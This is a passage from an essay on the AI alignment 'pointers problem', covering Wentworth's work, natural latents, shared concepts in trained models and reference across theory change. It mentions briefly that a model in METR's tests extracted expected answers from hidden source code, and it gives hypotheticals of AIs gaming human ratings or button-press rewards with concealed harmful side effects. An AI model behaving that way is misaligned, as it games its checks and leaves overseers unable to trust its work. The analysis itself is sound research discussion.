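De Blanc's agent replaces its own model. An AI that tries to do what a person wants has a similar problem even if its model never changes, because the person has a different one. The alignment researcher John Wentworth described this problem in 2020 in *The Pointers Problem*. Human values, he argued, depend on latent variables in people's world models. Ben's model of his command might look like this, with arrows for causal influence:

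```
robot's action ---> mug on tray ---> what Ben sees
                         |
                         v
                   Ben's utility
```

As with Hibbard and his dogs, Ben's utility depends on the mug itself and not on what he sees. The robot with the particle model has a different graph:

```
robot's action ---> positions of particles ---> light at the camera
```

The robot needs a way to identify which function of the particle positions, if any, corresponds to "mug on tray". This is the pointers problem. Wentworth writes that latent variables feel to a person like pointers to real things, and the problem is to say what they point to.

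The robot can't learn what Ben wants just by watching what he chooses. Suppose he assigns a value of 1 to having Ann's mug on the tray. After a certain action and a certain view of the kitchen, he thinks there is a 98 percent chance that it is there. Someone else might assign a value of 0.98 directly to that combination of action and view. If their values matched in this way for every combination, the two would always make the same choices, but they would still want different things. If Ben can't tell Ann's mug from the guest's replacement, the second person values the replacement just as highly as Ann's mug.

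Asking people to judge outcomes can fail for a similar reason. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. People rank a world low if its pictures show mass graves. But they can't inspect the whole world, so they miss a genocide that no picture shows, and the AI learns to prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

Some latent variables correspond to nothing. A person may want ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what an AI should do about that. By contrast, examining one tree gives information about others, and Wentworth thinks even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. The statistician Brian Everitt was more sceptical about latent variables in general. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes his 1984 complaint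 that researchers name the factors in their statistical models and then treat them as real. He thought "verbal ability", for example, was only shorthand for the correlations between certain tests. His warning is sound for factors derived from a few test scores. It is less convincing for mugs, because people can test the idea of a mug in ways that played no part in forming it, such as picking one up, weighing it or breaking it.

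An AI that uses the person's model may therefore make wrong predictions, while one that uses its own may be left with an undefined goal. A review posted below *The Pointers Problem* proposes starting with a loose model in which the goal makes sense and considering only hypotheses that come with a map into it. The kitchen robot could then adopt a particle model only if the model came with a rule for finding mugs among the particles. This keeps the goal defined, but somebody has to supply the maps, and the robot could never consider a correct theory for which nobody had found one.

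### Whether an ordinary sentence is enough

In the discussion under Wentworth's essay, one reader objected that English could identify the right variable in an AI's model. An advanced AI will probably understand what people mean by their words, the reader argued, so one can pick out the variable that matches "Ann's mug" by saying "Ann's mug". Making the AI care about that variable would be a separate problem of motivation. The reader imagined a long conversation with an alien that ends with a shared understanding of human happiness. The alien might still not care about human happiness, but it would need no further explanation of what the word refers to.

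Wentworth replied that an AI can know what someone means without doing it. Suppose developers train an AI to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what kind of generator the person wants and still design one with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button. Even if the right variable exists somewhere in the AI, the developers have to know which one it is, or have some other way to make the training signal depend on it.

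Another participant distinguished two kinds of understanding. An AI might apply "mug" to the same things Ben does, or it might only predict very well how he reacts to sentences containing the word. Getting better at predicting his reactions doesn't guarantee that the AI applies the word to the same things.

The objection looks stronger now than it did in 2020. Large language models translate most everyday goals correctly, and one would surely know that Ben doesn't want a tray of blue powder. For systems that take instructions in English, the sentence serves as the pointer. Wentworth's reply also changes the question somewhat, from which variable corresponds to "Ann's mug" to how to get a system to act on that variable. The change is reasonable because Ben needs answers to both questions. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted expected answers from hidden source code, and a misunderstanding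 of the task was not the most likely explanation.

Research on the internals of language models also gives some support to the reply. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods for separating concepts inside a model. The features that these methods found typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Changing one feature often affected many concepts, even in idealised conditions. So connecting a goal about mugs to a feature that becomes active for mugs may work poorly. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that existing human languages aren't adequate for describing what models have learned, and proposes new words for it. This is a problem for people who want to understand a model's own concepts, but it matters less to Ben, whose concept already has a word.

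### Two conditions for a concept that translates

Wentworth later looked for concepts that different models can be expected to share. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions under which a latent variable in one agent's model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another's. An earlier introduction, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, starts with an example in which Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends only the green ones to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines summarise everything the two pictures share, and nothing else.

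To see the conditions at work, suppose that Ann's mug is on the counter or the tray with equal probability, and that two cameras photograph it. Each image shows where the mug is. Each is also sharp or grainy, with equal probability and independently of the other. A natural latent must satisfy both of these conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know the latent variable, one image gives you no further information about the other.
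- **Redundancy:** you can work out the latent variable from either image alone.

| Candidate | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| A constant, which carries no information | No, because both images show the same location | Yes |
| The mug's location | Yes | Yes |
| The location and the graininess of the first image | Yes | No, because the second image doesn't reveal the graininess of the first |

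Only the location satisfies both. Suppose the robot explains the same images with a variable of its own, perhaps an enormous summary of particle positions. If this variable satisfies mediation, then the mug's location is a function of it, because the two images can share information only through the variable and each image reveals the location. The robot may have no word for the location, but somebody with full access to its model could calculate it.

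Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Ben wants this guarantee for every variable that another agent might use, his own must be a natural latent. The other agent could use the whole first image as its variable, because the two images are independent once the first is known. It could also use the whole second image. Ben's variable must be a function of the other agent's in both cases, so it must be redundant, meaning that each image alone determines it.

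The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. Suppose each camera independently reports the wrong location 1 percent of the time. The uncertainty about the location is one bit before anyone looks, the same as for a fair coin toss, and about 0.08 bits after one image. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the robot's variable has at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty left.

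In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, a coin's bias could be anything from always tails to always heads. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and seeing it leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority. The flips are independent once you know the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation, and by the theorem it determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits. The majority by itself isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't record how strong the bias is.

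The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to satisfying both conditions. You can work it out from any reasonably large part of the gas, and once you know it, measuring one part gives you almost no further information about distant parts. This partly answers de Blanc's example. If the quantum model explains why distant parts of the gas agree, some function of its variables must closely match the old temperature, even if the model doesn't include atoms. Wentworth and Lorell draw this conclusion for scientific theories in general, as long as the old theory predicted the relevant parts of the world correctly.

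### Where the guarantee can fail

The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the observations and divide them into the same parts, and that each agent's variable fully explains how those parts are related. A robot gets a new model partly because the old one made wrong predictions, so the assumption of shared predictions fails for at least some observations, though it may still hold for the ones that matter. For example, the particle model and the old model could make nearly the same predictions about where mugs appear in photographs.

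Two agents can make similar predictions and still have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gave an example in 2024. A cable carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the cable works and the output will copy the input, while the other is almost certain that it's broken and the output will be unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2^50. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But a natural latent for the first agent is the whole million-bit message, while an empty variable is a natural latent for the second.

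This is less damaging than it first seems. The agents disagree about as strongly as people ever do, since one in 2^50 is about one in a quadrillion, so it isn't surprising that they explain the cable differently. The post suggests that another measure of closeness might be better. It also gives a bound for one way of constructing natural latents, though the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows. Still, the example shows how quickly the latents can change. If the second agent received 50 bits of good evidence that the cable worked, its old variable would no longer be adequate.

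Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one requires some fact that both observations always reveal, and real cameras sometimes disagree. The approximate version allows for this, but it is unclear how widely it applies. The theorem concerns latents that each observation determines almost completely. A looser kind includes some randomness, and Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that wherever one of these exists, one of the stricter kind does too. An update to the web version of *Natural Latents* reports that the proof for the approximate case has a fatal flaw and that the problem remains open.

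The cameras can't detect who owns Ann's mug, so ownership isn't a natural latent over their images. It could be one over conversations, since either Ann or Ben could tell the robot whose mug it is, but the theorem would then apply only if the robot could predict what they say about mugs. Identifying M7 when there are two identical mugs is even harder. A chip in M7's rim could identify it in both Monday's and Tuesday's images, but without such a mark, nothing in the images shows which mug is M7 after the guest's swap.

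Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't identify it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, over which parts of the world. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes the research for having too few worked examples and for connecting the mathematics only loosely to real concepts. This seems fair, because temperature and biased coins suit the two conditions unusually well, whereas mugs belong together partly because people drink from them.

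### Whether trained models share concepts

Wentworth and Lorell argue that shared concepts are common in practice. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the possible referents. Researchers have found structures in neural networks that seem to correspond to human concepts. Developers can merge separately trained networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

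This evidence supports some convergence, but it doesn't show that the concepts come from the world. The networks learn from photographs, text and code that people made, so they may have picked up human concepts from that data. A robot that learned only from its own particle detectors would be a better test, since nobody would have sorted its data into mugs and trays.

Good predictions don't guarantee similar representations either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for the class of models it considers, that two models can fit the data arbitrarily close to optimally and still have dissimilar representations. It also suggests that larger models may tend to be more alike. This is compatible with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which guarantees only that one can calculate a natural latent from the other model, not that the other model stores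 it in a similar form. But a similar form would greatly help a programmer who has to find the mug in the robot's model.

### Water before and after chemistry

People have changed their models of the world many times while continuing to refer to the same things. In 1750, nobody knew that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. According to the causal accounts of Kripke and Putnam, English speakers who said "water" already referred to H2O, because they had attached the word to the stuff in rivers and wells and to anything else of the same kind. The word kept the same referent when chemists discovered water's composition.

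The same reasoning suggests that M7 still refers to Ann's mug after the robot gets a particle model, since the new model doesn't change which mug Ben held up on Monday. But the robot can't achieve its goal of fetching that mug if its new program can't find mugs among the particles.

People didn't have this problem with water, because they never completely replaced their old model. They still recognised water by its look and taste after chemistry added a further description. They also don't rely on the chemical description alone. Black tea is more than 99 percent H2O and seawater only about 96.5 percent, yet people call seawater water and tea something else. A robot that chose by H2O content alone might bring tea to someone who had asked for water.

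In other cases, what a word referred to was unsettled until people made a decision. In 1863, the chemist Alexis Damour found that jade was two different minerals. Earlier use of the word didn't clearly determine whether it referred to one of them or both. People went on using it for both, so someone who wanted to collect jade could carry on. Chemists who had spoken of phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from burning things, concluded that it didn't exist and dropped the word, so anyone who wanted to collect it had to give up or find a new goal.

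One commenter on the pointers problem observed that people regularly discover that something they valued isn't part of the world as they had imagined it, and that they have ways of dealing with this. The commenter suggested that an AI should learn the ways people would endorse on reflection, instead of having a single method of translation imposed from outside. This is good advice for cases like ghosts and jade, but the AI would first have to understand what people endorse, which requires concepts that it shares with them.

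Water is therefore good evidence that reference can survive a change of theory, but weaker evidence that a machine's goal would. Reference to water survived largely because people kept using the old ways of recognising it and settled the cases that those ways left open. A programmer can copy some of this by keeping the camera, the tracker and M7's anchor in use alongside the particle model, and by having the robot ask Ben whenever the old and new descriptions disagree about whether the mug is on the tray. Ben can easily say whether a bag of blue powder still counts as Ann's mug. He may need to think about a mug that Ann has glued together with a new handle, and he might want to ask her.
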